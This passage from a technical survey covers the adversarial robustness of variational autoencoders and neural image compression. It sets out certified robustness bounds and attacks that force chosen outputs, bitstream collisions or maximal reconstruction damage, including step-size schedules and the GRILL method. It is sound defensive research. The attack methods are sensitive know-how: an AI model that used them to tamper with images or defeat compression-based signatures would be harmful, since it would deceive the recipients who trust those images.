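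The bound is cautious in two ways. It is based on the worst arrangement of safe codes, which a trained decoder is unlikely to have, and step 4 uses the Frobenius norm of M where the largest singular value would be enough. If an encoder stretches 20 directions equally, the Frobenius norm is √20, or about 4.5, times the largest singular value, which makes the bound too small by the same factor.

Other simplifications could make the bound too large. The proof ignores the perturbation's effect on the encoder's standard deviations, although this effect caused little of the damage in tests. The approximation Mδ is exact for a piecewise linear network only if the perturbed image stays in the same linear region as the original. In classifiers, it usually doesn't. The formula is therefore an estimate rather than a strict guarantee for perturbations of practical size.

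### Testing the bound with the maximum damage attack

Camuto and colleagues compared the bound with margins they estimated by attacking the model. They ran the maximum damage attack from five random starts, with an initial perturbation budget of 10. This attack pushes the reconstruction as far as possible from the original one. They then drew many codes for the perturbed image and counted how many reconstructions were within r. If fewer than half were, they lowered the budget and tried again.

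Across 5 separately trained networks and 25 inputs, the bound rose almost in proportion to the estimated margin and seemed fairly tight. When the margin was larger, attacks also reduced the decoder's log-likelihood for the original image by less. But the margin is estimated by running an attack, so the estimate will be too large if small singular values weaken the attack's gradients, a problem that Krishnamurthy Ramanaik and colleagues describe. The experiment therefore supports using the bound to rank models and inputs, but it cannot confirm that every perturbation below the bound is harmless.

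### When encoder noise helps

With p held fixed, doubling σ_min doubles the margin, but more encoder noise also scatters the reconstructions and lowers p. Suppose the decoder returns a single latent number unchanged and r = 1. Raising the noise's standard deviation from 0.25 to 0.5 and then to 1 lowers p from 0.9999 to 0.95 and then to 0.68. The numerator σ_min · Φ⁻¹(p) falls from 0.96 to 0.85 and then to 0.48. Above a standard deviation of about 1.48, p is below one half and there is no margin.

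In this example, adding noise to a finished model only shrinks the guarantee. Noise during training can still help by changing what the networks learn. Willetts and colleagues write that an autoencoder with almost no noise can behave like a lookup table, in which neighbouring codes can stand for unrelated images, so a small change in the code may produce a completely different image. If noise spreads each image's code over a region, good reconstruction requires nearby codes to decode to similar images.

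Camuto and colleagues tested the effect by training MNIST models with a constant of 0, 0.1, 0.5 or 1 added to the encoder's standard deviation. Models with larger constants had larger estimated margins and reconstructed the originals better from noisy or attacked inputs. Because each model was trained with its own noise level, the improvement could come from the noise itself or from the smoother networks it produced. Camuto and colleagues did not run a matching test on the Jacobian, because penalising its norm directly made the models worse at generating images.

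### Stronger penalties and layered codes

A β-VAE multiplies the KL term of the ELBO by a constant β. A value above 1 makes the encoder pay more for codes that differ from the prior. Camuto and colleagues proved that the best code distribution for a given decoder is then

q(z|x) ∝ p(z) · p(x|z)^(1/β)

A large β flattens the likelihood p(x|z), leaving a distribution closer to the prior. For example, suppose the prior is a standard Gaussian and the decoder returns z unchanged, with a standard deviation of 0.1 in its likelihood. The formula gives these encoders:

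| β | Encoder's standard deviation | Encoder's mean |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.03 | 0.999x |
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.99x |
| 10 | 0.30 | 0.91x |
| 1,000 | 0.95 | 0.09x |

The deviation grows and the Jacobian, here the factor in front of x, shrinks. Both changes raise the bound if p stays high. At β = 1,000, though, the code is mostly noise and the reconstruction hardly depends on the input. For any r below about 0.64, this model fails the criterion even without an attack. For a larger r it passes, but only because it returns much the same output for every image and the criterion measures stability rather than accuracy.

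Camuto and colleagues tested β values of 0.1, 1 and 10 on MNIST. As the formula predicts, a larger β gave noisier encoders, smaller Jacobian norms and wider estimated margins. Reconstructions also stayed closer to the original images under maximum damage attacks.

Willetts and colleagues had earlier looked for a penalty that harms reconstruction less, and chose the total correlation. This is the KL divergence between the distribution of codes over the whole dataset and the product of the separate distributions of each latent number, and it is zero when the latent numbers vary independently. Researchers had introduced both this penalty and the β-VAE to obtain "disentangled" codes, in which each latent number controls one recognisable feature, such as hair colour. Willetts and colleagues found that the penalty made models harder to attack, but generally not because the codes were better disentangled.

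In targeted latent attacks on models of simple shapes, chairs and 3D faces, a heavier total-correlation penalty left the attacker further from the target on all three datasets. The attacks covered several latent sizes and 50 values of λ, which penalizes the size of the perturbation. In many cases the effect partly reversed when the total-correlation penalty became too large. A heavier penalty also made reconstructions less detailed, though the loss was smaller than in a β-VAE.

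To recover the lost detail, Willetts and colleagues used several layers of latent codes. Stacking the layers did not by itself bring the same gain in robustness. They suggested that this was because the decoder received only the bottom layer, so an attacker needed to change only that layer. In their Seatbelt-VAE, the decoder receives every layer and the total-correlation penalty applies to the top one. At the heaviest penalties, the attacker's final loss rose about ten-million-fold. That number exaggerates the benefit, because a KL divergence between narrow distributions can be enormous without a matching change in the image. A more direct measure, the negative log-likelihood of the target image after the attack, roughly doubled.

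They also trained classifiers on an autoencoder's latent codes and attacked the autoencoder. The pre-attack accuracies below are the post-attack accuracies plus the reported drops.

| Dataset and model | Before attack | Under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Street-view house numbers, standard VAE | 72% | 15% |
| Street-view house numbers, total-correlation penalty | 69% | 46% |
| Street-view house numbers, Seatbelt-VAE | 78% | 57% |
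| CIFAR-10 (small colour photos), standard VAE | 57% | 16% |
| CIFAR-10, total-correlation penalty | 49% | 26% |
| CIFAR-10, Seatbelt-VAE | 48% | 39% |

On CIFAR-10, both defences lowered performance by 8 or 9 percentage points when there was no attack. These tests used a single penalty, λ = 1, which may have produced perturbations of different sizes on different models. They also do not rule out a stronger attack.

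### Guarantees fixed before training

A developer cannot choose a level of robustness in advance by using a heavier penalty or Camuto and colleagues' formula, which needs quantities measured on the trained model. Barrett and colleagues instead fix the Lipschitz constants before training. These constants are a for the decoder, b for the encoder's mean and c for its standard deviation, and s is the L2 norm of the standard deviations at x. They require the reconstruction to move by at most r with probability greater than η. Unlike Camuto and colleagues, they compare two random reconstructions, one from the perturbed image and one from the original.

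Their margin lemma gives two lower limits on the safe perturbation size, and the larger one applies. The simpler limit is the largest ‖δ‖ for which

b²‖δ‖² + (c‖δ‖ + 2s)² ≤ (1 − η)(r/a)²

If the left side exceeds the right even at ‖δ‖ = 0, this limit certifies nothing.

The two outputs can differ by more than r only if their codes are more than r/a apart. The left side is an upper limit on the average squared distance between the codes. By Markov's inequality, the probability that a non-negative quantity exceeds a threshold is at most its average divided by that threshold. Dividing the left side by (r/a)² therefore gives an upper limit on the probability of failure. The other limit uses a tail bound for the chi-squared distribution instead of Markov's inequality and is sometimes tighter.

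If the encoder's standard deviations are also fixed, c is zero and the simpler limit is the same for every input:

√((1 − η)(r/a)² − 4s²) / b

In their MNIST experiments, Barrett and colleagues used r = 8, η = 0.5, s = 0.1 and 10 latent numbers. The formula gives a margin of about 0.22 with a = b = 5 and about 0.05 with a = b = 10. The chi-squared limit is smaller in both cases.

These guarantees are weak in practice. An L2 norm of 0.22 spread evenly over 784 pixels is about 0.008 per pixel, and r = 8 allows the output to change by as much as erasing 64 white pixels. The demonstration attack allowed perturbations with a norm of up to 3, more than 13 times the larger margin. However, the certified models withstood attacks better than standard ones, and every estimated margin exceeded its bound, often by a lot.

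To enforce the constants, Barrett and colleagues use weight matrices that preserve lengths and an activation function that sorts its inputs instead of setting negative values to zero. They multiply the output of each of the three layers by the cube root of the desired constant, which is about 1.71 for a constant of 5. The constant for the whole network is at most the product of its layers' constants, but Brau and colleagues note that for ordinary networks this product is usually far larger than the actual constant. For example, if one layer doubles only the first of two numbers and the next doubles only the second, the product is 4, although the two layers together at most double any distance.

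Smaller constants gave wider margins but worse reconstructions. Barrett and colleagues found a useful range of about 5 to 10. Reconstruction suffered too much below that range, and models above it were about as vulnerable as standard ones. The constrained encoders also spread their codes far beyond the prior, so codes drawn from the prior to generate new images often fell in regions where the decoder had not been trained. A heavier KL penalty reduced this problem. The networks had three layers of up to 512 units, small enough to train on a 2017 laptop.

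### Certified training without fixed constants

Xu, Banerjee and colleagues (2025), in *Support is All You Need for Certified VAE Training*, removed both the fixed Lipschitz constants and the fixed noise. Their method, CIVET, calculates a limit on the worst error during training and adjusts the weights to lower it:

1. Take all images within an L∞ budget of a training image and pass the range of each pixel value through the encoder. This gives a range for every mean and standard deviation.
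2. Find a box of codes that contains at least 95% of the draws from every Gaussian in those ranges. For one latent number with a mean between 0 and 0.2 and a standard deviation of at most 0.1, the interval from −0.165 to 0.365 is enough.
3. Pass the box through the decoder to get an upper limit on the reconstruction error for any code inside it.
4. Adjust the encoder and decoder to reduce this limit. In practice, CIVET combines the limits from three boxes covering 65%, 80% and 95% of the draws.

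On MNIST with a budget of 0.1, CIVET reduced the certified mean squared error from 0.1426 for standard training to 0.0089. The maximum damage attack reached 0.0078 on the CIVET model, so the certified limit leaves little room for a stronger attack. On the standard model, the attack reached 0.0873, well below the certified limit. CIVET training raised the error without an attack only from 0.0023 to 0.0027.

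CIVET also beat the Lipschitz method in most comparisons. On CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255, its certified error was 0.0153, compared with 0.0267 for the Lipschitz method, although the Lipschitz method had slightly better certified results on MNIST with a budget of 0.3. These comparisons used L∞ budgets, for which CIVET trains directly, whereas Barrett and colleagues derived their guarantee for L2 perturbations. Training CIVET on CIFAR-10 took 296 minutes, compared with 73 for the Lipschitz method and 45 for standard training. The image models were small, with three convolutional layers and one linear layer in both the encoder and the decoder.

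### Larger models

Standard attention, the core operation in transformers, has no finite Lipschitz constant. Researchers have built modified versions that have one, but Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks. Even a finite constant can be too large to be useful. *Off the Rails* (2026), a study of attacks on driving software, bounds how far a perturbation can move an image encoder's features, but reports that the constant is typically so large that a pixel budget of 8/255 can still allow the features to move orders of magnitude more than the size of the perturbation.

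Several recent certificates for larger systems protect classifier labels or ownership marks rather than reconstructions. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (Shpilevskiy, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) uses a diffusion model to certify a classifier's labels on ImageNet photographs. *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (2026) also certifies a classifier, by converting a margin between latent codes into a margin for the input. *Cert-LAS* (2026) aims to certify that a hidden ownership mark in a text-to-image diffusion model survives changes to the model's weights. For language models that also accept images, the survey *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) finds that certification suits individual encoders best and remains difficult for the whole path from input to generated text.

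Developers can still train larger autoencoders to resist attacks, but without a certificate of robustness. *Enhancing Variational Autoencoders with Smooth Robust Latent Encoding* (2025) applies adversarial training, in which the model learns from perturbed images, to an autoencoder of the kind used in latent diffusion. Brau and colleagues explain that adversarial training gives no guarantee because the attack used in training only approximates the worst perturbation, so a better attack may still succeed.

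## Experiments that force an autoencoder to output a chosen image

A successful attack complements a mathematical bound by giving a perturbation size that is known to be large enough to do damage. The first attacks on autoencoders had the demanding goal of making the model rebuild one particular wrong image from an input that still looked like the original. Three studies from 2016 to 2018 tried this on small images. Two concluded that autoencoders are hard to attack, and the other concluded that they are vulnerable.

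### A steady trade-off instead of a tipping point

Tabacof and colleagues trained variational and plain autoencoders on MNIST digits, reduced to black and white, and on SVHN, a set of colour street-view house numbers. They picked 25 random pairs of an original and a target image and attacked each pair with 100 different values of the penalty λ. Because a variational autoencoder's output is random, they averaged 100 samples for each result.

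The first attack minimised the distance between the output and the target image, but it only blurred the reconstruction. The second, a latent attack, brought the perturbed image's code close to the target's code. For some pairs of input and target images, the model then reconstructed something close to the target.

They plotted each attack as a point on a graph with two scaled axes:

- The horizontal axis is the L2 norm of the perturbation. Zero means no change, and 1 is the distance from the original to the target, enough for the attacker to submit the target image itself.
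- The vertical axis is the distance from the output to the target image. The value is 1 for the normal reconstruction of the original and 0 for the normal reconstruction of the target, which is about the best result an attacker can expect.

The curve fell in a nearly straight line to a "hinge", where the perturbed image's code essentially equalled the target's, and then stayed flat. If the hinge is at 0.4, for example, a distortion of 0.2 gets the code about halfway to the target's. Tabacof and colleagues had hoped to see a sudden drop at some small distortion, but perturbations as small as those that fool classifiers left the reconstructions essentially unchanged. The hinge was well below 1 in all cases. It was slightly higher for variational autoencoders than for plain ones, and much higher for MNIST than for SVHN.

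They then attacked classifiers on the same two datasets in the same way. The probability of the wrong class jumped abruptly as the distortion grew, but when they converted each probability p back into its logit, log(p/(1 − p)), the plot became a straight line too. The logit is the raw score that the last layer converts into a probability, and this conversion turns a steady rise into a jump. An attacker can stop just past the jump when attacking a classifier, but has to keep increasing the distortion nearly to the end of the line to get a complete image from an autoencoder.

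This explains much of the difference but does not measure it. The classifier graphs plot distortion on a different scale, centred on the point where the label changes, so only the shapes of the two sets of graphs can be compared. The tasks are also unequal, because the classifier attack has to raise one of ten scores above the rest, while the autoencoder attack has to set hundreds or thousands of pixel values.

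### Three attacks on a shared compression model

Controlling the output is most useful to an attacker when one person encodes an image and another decodes it, as in the kitten-photo scenario of Kos and colleagues. The attacker there has a copy of the shared model but cannot change the transmitted codes, so they put the doctored photo on a web page and wait for the sender to choose it.

If a surveillance system compresses its video with an autoencoder before analysing it, the analysis may run on images the attacker chose. Gondim-Ribeiro and colleagues gave the example of a contract that changes into a different contract during transmission. In each case, the perturbed input must pass as the original and the output as the target.

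Kos and colleagues tested variational autoencoders and VAE-GANs, and reported mainly the VAE-GAN results because the VAE-GAN reconstructions were sharper. They compared the three attacks described earlier, which aim at a classifier trained on the latent codes, the ELBO with a new reconstruction target, and the latent code itself. Each attack ran for the same number of steps.

| Attack | MNIST: mean L2 distortion | MNIST: seconds per 1,000 examples | SVHN: mean L2 distortion | SVHN: seconds per 1,000 examples |
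|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier | 3.36 | 277 | 1.77 | 274 |
| ELBO | 3.68 | 734 | 2.36 | 895 |
| Latent | 2.96 | 236 | 2.80 | 242 |

On MNIST, the latent attack was the fastest and used the smallest perturbations. When the target was a zero, it made almost all of 100 other digits come out as zeros. With the classifier attack, many of the same digits were still recognisable as something other than a zero. Random noise of a similar size did not noticeably change the reconstructions, so the direction of the perturbation mattered, not just its size.

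On SVHN, the latent attack produced about 85 convincing zeros in 100 attempts, while the ELBO attack produced about 5. The latent attack's perturbations were 19% larger on average, which makes the comparison slightly unfair but seems unlikely to explain such a wide gap. On CelebA, a set of celebrity faces scaled to 64 by 64 pixels, the ELBO attack produced better likenesses of the target with a smaller mean distortion (8.98 against 9.78). Since each attack did better on one dataset, neither is a reliable test on its own.

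The results also cast doubt on the failed output attack of Tabacof and colleagues. Kos and colleagues thought this attack sounded similar to their ELBO attack, which they had found very successful. Their figures are more mixed, since it worked on MNIST and CelebA but mostly failed on SVHN. The two groups used different models and search methods, and nobody ran both attacks on the same network to find out which difference mattered.

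Even the successful attacks did not always meet the scenario's first condition. In a sample of 12 SVHN images, 11 came out as the target digit, zero. But two of the 12 perturbed inputs already looked like zeros, and two more looked like either the original digit or a zero, depending on whether the viewer focused on the light or the dark areas.

### Scoring by a classifier

Kos and colleagues wanted to score many attacks without inspecting each picture. They used a classifier trained on latent codes, but did not apply it to the perturbed image directly:

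1. Run the perturbed image through the autoencoder and keep the reconstruction.
2. Run the reconstruction through the encoder to get a second code.
3. Classify the second code.

They recorded how often the result left the original class and how often it reached the target class. The extra pass matters because the classifier's label may not match what the decoder outputs. When the classifier attack targeted the digit 4, the classifier labelled every perturbed image as a 4 before the extra pass and none as a 4 after it. Most of the reconstructions looked like 5s.

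The score still depends on the classifier and the choice of target image. In one MNIST test of the latent attack, the target was a particular 8, but the classifier labeled none of the outputs as an 8. It labeled every output that started from a 0 as a 0, and no output that started from any other digit kept its original label. This suggests that the classifier labeled the reconstructed 8 as a 0, so the attack may have produced the target image every time. On SVHN, which also used one target image per class, the success rate was between 90% and 99% for the chosen 5 and between 5% and 14% for the chosen 8. A different 8 could have given a very different result.

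In one comparison, Kos and colleagues also reported identical success rates for the latent and ELBO attacks on all 90 pairs of MNIST digits, which they attributed to the shared target image. Two searches with different objectives are unlikely to agree to two decimal places for every pair, so these figures are weak evidence that the attacks are equally strong.

### The area under the distortion–distortion curve

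Gondim-Ribeiro and colleagues objected that the classifier score needs labelled data and tests whether the output belongs to the right class, not whether it looks like the target. They returned to the graph of Tabacof and colleagues, named it the distortion–distortion plot, and used the area under its curve as a score. The score is near 0 if a tiny perturbation reaches the target and near 1 if no perturbation gets close. They reported it multiplied by 100.

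If the curve falls in a straight line to zero, where the output reaches the target, at a distortion of 0.5 and then stays there, the area under it is 0.25. A score of 25 therefore corresponds roughly to an attack that needs a perturbation half as large as the difference between the two pictures.

They scored six models: a fully connected variational autoencoder, a convolutional one, and four versions of DRAW. DRAW is a variational autoencoder that builds its output on a canvas over several steps. At each step, its encoder receives the input and the difference between the input and the canvas so far, and its decoder adds to the canvas. An optional attention mechanism restricts each step to a small window of the image. Tabacof and colleagues had suggested that the feedback from the canvas could make DRAW more robust.

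Gondim-Ribeiro and colleagues tested six models on three datasets, with two latent sizes and two attacks, for a total of 72 combinations, which they call treatments. For each treatment, they used 20 image pairs and 51 values of λ, including zero. The table gives the average scores over the three datasets. Higher scores mean more resistance to the attacks.

| Model | Latent attack | Output attack |
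|---|---|---|
| Fully connected VAE | 25 | 27 |
| Convolutional VAE | 27 | 33 |
| DRAW, 1 step, no attention | 19 | 27 |
| DRAW, 1 step, with attention | 33 | 37 |
| DRAW, 16 steps, no attention | 75 | 26 |
| DRAW, 16 steps, with attention | 95 | 47 |

Gondim-Ribeiro and colleagues concluded that DRAW was much more resistant and that both its repeated steps and its attention contributed. The results of the output attack support only part of this. Without attention, going from 1 step to 16 raised the latent score from 19 to 75 but barely changed the output score, from 27 to 26. An attacker who can choose between the two attacks would therefore find this 16-step model about as easy to attack as a plain variational autoencoder. With attention, the extra steps did raise the output score, from 37 to 47. The researchers also averaged the scores from the two attacks, which gave the strongest model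 a 71. This average overstates the model's resistance, because an attacker needs only the attack that works better.

*On the Adversarial Robustness of Generative Autoencoders in the Latent Space* (2023) uses a later area score that replaces pixel distance with SSIM and LPIPS, which measure how similar two images look. It plots both measures as the attack gets stronger, with an all-black image as the target. These measures partly avoid the faults of pixel distance, but an all-black target does not test whether the attacker can produce a detailed picture.

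### Were the models robust or the attacks weak?

The scoring method provides a test of the attacks. Submitting the target image gives the point (1, 0) on the plot, and leaving the input unchanged gives (0, 1). The output attack minimises the distance to the target plus λ times the distortion, so if the search finds the true minimum, the result must be at least as good as both of these choices. For any λ, that puts it on or below the straight line between the two points. The area under this line is 0.5, so a perfect output attack cannot score above 50 on any model, apart from small deviations caused by random sampling.

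On MNIST, the output attack gave 56 for the convolutional autoencoder and 69 for the 16-step DRAW model with attention, so in both cases the search failed to find better perturbations that certainly existed.

The same limit does not strictly apply to the latent attack, which minimises a distance between codes rather than images. But one of the 51 settings was λ = 0, at which distortion is not penalised and the attacker can turn the original into the target. A score of 95 means that the output hardly approached the target at any setting. The search must have stalled, so the score reflects the search more than the model's resistance to attack. Krishnamurthy Ramanaik and colleagues later traced similar failures of untargeted attacks to gradients that shrink inside the network. The same could happen in DRAW, where a gradient may have to pass back through 16 rounds of encoding, random sampling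 and decoding, but the 2018 experiments did not test this.

A second group found the same gap between the attacks. Sun, Chen and Huang (2020), in *Double Backpropagation for Training Autoencoders against Adversarial Attack*, trained the 16-step DRAW model with attention on CelebA. On a scale from 0 to 1, it scored 0.934 against the latent attack but only 0.232 against the output attack, about the same as an ordinary variational autoencoder at 0.238. Attention still helped against the output attack, raising the score from 0.198 to 0.232 on CelebA and from 0.143 to 0.361 on MNIST. (The headings of the results table appear to swap the defended and undefended models. The figures here follow the text, which gives the defended models the higher scores.)

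Sun and colleagues proposed a defence that penalises the squared norm of the reconstruction loss's gradient with respect to the input during training. It raised the plain autoencoder's output score on CelebA from 0.238 to 0.369, and DRAW's on MNIST from 0.361 to 0.605. A perfect attack would give a score of at most 0.5, so at least part of DRAW's improvement came from a less effective search. Smaller gradients can make a model more stable, but they can also make a gradient attack fail to find perturbations that still exist.

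The evidence supports the claim that making an autoencoder output a whole chosen image usually takes a visible perturbation. This is narrower than Tabacof and colleagues' claim that autoencoders are "much more robust" than classifiers. All three studies found that visible perturbations were needed to some extent, and Gondim-Ribeiro and colleagues reported no attack that reproduced the target well without immediately visible changes to the input. The experiments do not establish the smallest perturbation that would work, and the ranking of the models depends on the attack.

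More image pairs would not have solved this problem. Gondim-Ribeiro and colleagues reported 95% confidence intervals of 1 to 3 points for the averages in the table. These intervals show how much the score might change with other pairs, but not how much it would fall under a better attack. For the strongest model, changing the attack changed the score by 48 points.

The small samples limit other conclusions. With 20 or 25 pairs, a rare but very damaging perturbation could easily go unnoticed. The largest pictures were 64 by 64 pixels, and results did not change in a simple way with size or complexity. Gondim-Ribeiro and colleagues called CelebA the hardest dataset to attack, but its average score over all attacks was 40, against 47 for the much simpler MNIST. The count of 85 convincing zeros against 5 is also uncertain because it relies on visual judgement, with no agreed threshold. The classifier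 scores are consistent with it, however, as between 48% and 71% of the latent attacks reached the target zero, compared with at most 6% of the ELBO attacks. Gondim-Ribeiro and colleagues chose the area score partly because it matched their own impression of the pictures, so it is not an independent check on that impression.

### Full-size photographs

Neural image compression made the sender-and-receiver scenario more practical. These systems are autoencoders that round the latent code and pack it into a short file. Chen and Ma (2021) noted in *Towards Robust Neural Image Compression* that earlier attacks on variational autoencoders had mainly used very low-resolution images. Their own targeted attack worked well on images the size of MNIST digits but was hard to apply to large photographs, so they aimed it at one part of the picture, such as a face or text. The attack was more effective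 when the perturbation could extend slightly into the background, because each output pixel also depends on the input around it.

In *Control Your View*, Liang, Lin and colleagues (2026) replaced entire photographs of 768 by 512 pixels with chosen images. Ordinary projected gradient descent failed. They explained that a good compression model copies almost any normal image, so its Jacobian is close to the identity matrix and the gradient points from the original to the target. The attack moves the pixels in that direction until it reaches the perturbation budget, and the output is only a faint blend of the two pictures. To get further, the attack has to find one of the narrow regions of input space where the model magnifies small changes.

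This search needs large steps to find such a region and small steps to stay inside it. In one example with a budget of 0.08 on the 0-to-1 pixel scale, a fixed step of 0.005 still produced nearly the same blend after 500 steps. A fixed step of 0.01 got past the blend but then did not converge on a good solution. Liang and colleagues started with large steps and halved the step size after each fifth of the run. With no other change, this schedule brought the output closer to the target than any fixed step size they tried, on all four compression models.

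The result shows that a standard attack can make a model look safe when it is not, but attacking the model still takes a lot of computation and can visibly change the image. With a budget of 0.10, more than three times the 8/255 common in tests on classifiers, the longest runs left a typical error of 0.07 to 0.12 per pixel value relative to the target. Runs took from 500 to 40,000 steps depending on the model, and Liang and colleagues compare the computation needed to attack one image to that needed to train a small model. Success also depended on the random starting point. The test used 22 source photographs but only two targets, one for each orientation, so it does not show how much the choice of target matters.

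The attack also makes the compressed files much larger. On three of the models, bits per pixel rose about 6-fold, 9-fold and 24-fold, and on the fourth the encoder did not finish within 300 seconds. A sender who uses compression to save bandwidth would have good reason to notice the increase.

An attacker who can change the transmitted code does not need to perturb the input image, so the perturbation budget that limited the earlier attacks does not apply. *Rethinking Security in Semantic Communication* (2025) studies an attacker between the two parties who can read and rewrite the code but cannot alter the encoder or decoder. The attacker optimises the code until the receiver's decoder produces the desired content. The experiment therefore tests the security of the link and the decoder, but not the robustness of the encoder.

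### Two pictures with the same compressed file

Madden, Dorje and Li (2025), in *Bitstream Collisions in Neural Image Compression via Adversarial Perturbations*, tried to perturb an image so that it compressed to exactly the same bits as the target, a stricter goal than producing a similar output. If a digital signature were computed from the compressed file, an attacker could use such a collision to swap one picture for the other and the signature would still be valid.

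Rounding blocks useful gradients, so the attack skipped it and minimised the distance between the unrounded codes of the altered picture and the target. Ordinary gradient descent either stopped too far from the target's code or turned the whole picture into the target. The attack therefore updated only the pixels in every third row, so that much of the original picture survived.

This attack succeeded every time on two simpler compression models at the three lowest quality settings, using faces, ImageNet photographs and the Kodak test set, all at 256 by 256 pixels. On these models, it never succeeded at the fifth setting or above, where the files are longer. On a third model, which has a more elaborate probability model for the code, it succeeded in 4% to 33% of cases at the two lowest settings and never at higher ones. Projected gradient descent and another standard attack failed every time,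 and no attack produced a collision in JPEG.

This comparison exaggerates the advantage of the new method, because projected gradient descent had a perturbation limit of 0.1 while the new attack had none. Madden and colleagues also tried larger limits, but when the limit was large enough for projected gradient descent to succeed in 5% of cases, its images bore almost no resemblance to the originals. The collision images were also visibly noisy. On the two simpler models, their distance from the original was usually between two thirds and four fifths of their distance from the target, so a person comparing them with the original would see the change.

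Storing some of each model's numbers at half precision reduced the attack's success rate to zero on all three models. Matching every bit requires extreme accuracy, and the coarser arithmetic disrupted the search. Madden and colleagues reran the same attack but did not try one adapted to half precision, so it is not clear whether the collisions had disappeared or had only become harder to find.

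## Experiments that maximise reconstruction damage

An attacker can spoil the output without steering it towards a chosen image. Kos and colleagues tried an untargeted latent attack with no fixed limit on the size of the perturbation, and it usually failed. Later researchers set a fixed limit and measured how much damage an attack could do within it.

### Moving the latent code as far as possible

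Kuzina and colleagues ran such an attack on variational autoencoders for Fashion MNIST, a set of small greyscale images of clothes. They limited the perturbation's norm to 1, built 300 perturbed inputs from 50 images, and repeated the test on models with different values of β, the weight on the KL penalty. They measured how far the code moved using the KL divergence, averaged over both orders, and compared the reconstructions using multi-scale structural similarity, a score from 0 to 1 that compares two images at several resolutions.

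The attacks moved the code less when β was larger, which made the encoder seem more robust, but they still changed the reconstructions. A likely reason is that a larger β packs the codes closer together. Their average divergence from the prior fell from 22.5 at β = 0.5 to 3.9 at β = 10, so a shorter move may reach the code of a different garment.

This seems to contradict Camuto and colleagues, who found on MNIST that a larger β kept reconstructions closer to the originals. The effect may depend on the dataset. In *Alleviating Adversarial Attacks on Variational Autoencoders with MCMC*, Kuzina, Welling and Tomczak (2022) ran attacks on MNIST and Fashion MNIST with an L∞ budget of 0.2. A heavier penalty raised the similarity between the original and attacked reconstructions from 0.36 to 0.50 on MNIST, but lowered it from 0.47 to 0.41 on Fashion MNIST.

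In the 2021 study, Kuzina and colleagues also attacked NVAE, the model with many layers of latent codes, but only with a targeted attack, using 15 celebrity faces and 3 targets. When the attack matched only the top layer of codes, the perturbed faces had a similarity of 0.99 to the originals, but their reconstructions had a similarity of only 0.25 to the original reconstructions. Matching eight layers raised the measured divergence between codes from 270 to 803, perhaps partly because it counted more layers, but the reconstructions changed less, with a similarity of 0.46. The divergence between codes is therefore a poor measure of damage to the reconstruction.

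### How a weak attack makes a model look robust

An output attack measures reconstruction damage directly, but it can still miss most of the possible damage. Suppose an encoder maps inputs a and b to codes 2a and b, and a decoder maps codes c and d to outputs 10c³ and 0.2d. The original input is (0, 0), and the perturbation may have an L2 norm of at most 0.1. Adding 0.1 to a changes the output by 10 × 0.2³ = 0.08, while adding 0.1 to b changes it by only 0.02.

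An output attack that starts from a = b = 0.001 gets stuck at a local maximum. At the starting point, the first output rises by only 0.00024 per unit of a, while the second rises by 0.2 per unit of b. The attack therefore puts the budget into b and stops at a distance of 0.02, because any small shift from b towards a would lower the distance. A researcher who relied on this result would think the model four times as stable as it is.

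The decoder's Jacobian has a singular value near zero at the starting point. Krishnamurthy Ramanaik and colleagues blame this condition for stalled attacks on real autoencoders. Backpropagation multiplies the gradient by each layer's transposed Jacobian in turn, so if three layers each scale a direction by 0.01, a millionth of the gradient remains in that direction.

This would not hide any weakness in a purely linear model, because a direction that shrinks the gradient shrinks the damage by the same factor. The example has a hidden weakness because the decoder is flat near the original and steep further away.

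Krishnamurthy Ramanaik and colleagues describe each layer by its condition number, the largest singular value of its weight matrix divided by the smallest nonzero one. They call a layer ill-conditioned when this number is far above 1. For example, a layer with singular values 4 and 0.001 has a condition number of 4,000. They set the number to infinity for a matrix whose rank is lower than its number of inputs, which includes any layer with fewer outputs than inputs. They also report the smallest singular value, because a layer that multiplies everything by 0.001 has a condition number of 1 but still shrinks every gradient a thousandfold.

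### How GRILL keeps a usable gradient

GRILL, their attack described earlier, treats every boundary between layers as a place where an encoder could end and a decoder begin. For a network of n layers, let dₖ be the distance between the perturbed and original signals after layer k, and D the distance between the two reconstructions. Each boundary contributes the product dₖD, and D is the same for all of them, so the attack objective is

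maximise D · (d₁ + d₂ + … + dₙ₋₁)

By the product rule, its gradient is

(d₁ + … + dₙ₋₁) · ∇D + D · (∇d₁ + … + ∇dₙ₋₁)

The gradient ∇D passes back through every layer, while ∇d₁ passes through only one. An ill-conditioned layer therefore weakens the gradients measured after it but not those measured before it.

In the example with inputs a and b, the code is the only intermediate layer. At a = b = 0.001, the gradient of the product is about 0.00036 for a and 0.00054 for b, so small steps increase both. Once a has grown, the cubic output becomes steep, and the attack shifts the budget to a and reaches 0.08.

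An attacker could also drop D and maximise the plain sum of the layer distances. The factor D scales the term that contains the ∇dₖ without changing its direction, so if ∇D were exactly zero, both attacks would push a single image in the same direction at each step. In tests on NVAE and on DiffAE, an autoencoder that uses a diffusion model as its decoder, the plain sum did less damage than GRILL. Either ∇D still carried some useful signal, or GRILL benefited from D giving more weight to the steps and batches in which the output had already moved further.

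### Tests on five autoencoders

Krishnamurthy Ramanaik and colleagues compared GRILL with latent and output attacks, using three distance measures. For each configuration, they computed one universal perturbation and measured the L2 damage to the output over 2,000 samples. They attacked NVAE, DiffAE, a β-VAE, a TC-VAE (which penalises total correlation) and a masked autoencoder, which is trained to fill in hidden parts of an image. The gains below are relative to the strongest standard attack on each model.

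| Model | Training images | L∞ budget | Ill-conditioning | Extra damage from GRILL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVAE | Celebrity faces | 0.025–0.05 | Severe, in many layers | 38–57% |
| DiffAE | Faces | 0.21–0.30 | Severe, in the last encoder layer | 14–16% |
| TC-VAE | Celebrity faces | 0.04–0.07 | Mild | Up to 13% |
| β-VAE | Celebrity faces | 0.04–0.07 | Mild | Little or none |
| Masked autoencoder | ImageNet photographs | 0.05–0.09 | Mild | Little or none |

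The gains were largest on the model with the most ill-conditioned layers, as the explanation predicts. The TC-VAE is an exception, because GRILL helped even though none of its layers had a very high condition number. The researchers take this as a sign that GRILL does more than restore weak gradients. The pattern cannot show that conditioning caused the gains, because there were only five models and they also differed in size, training data and budget.

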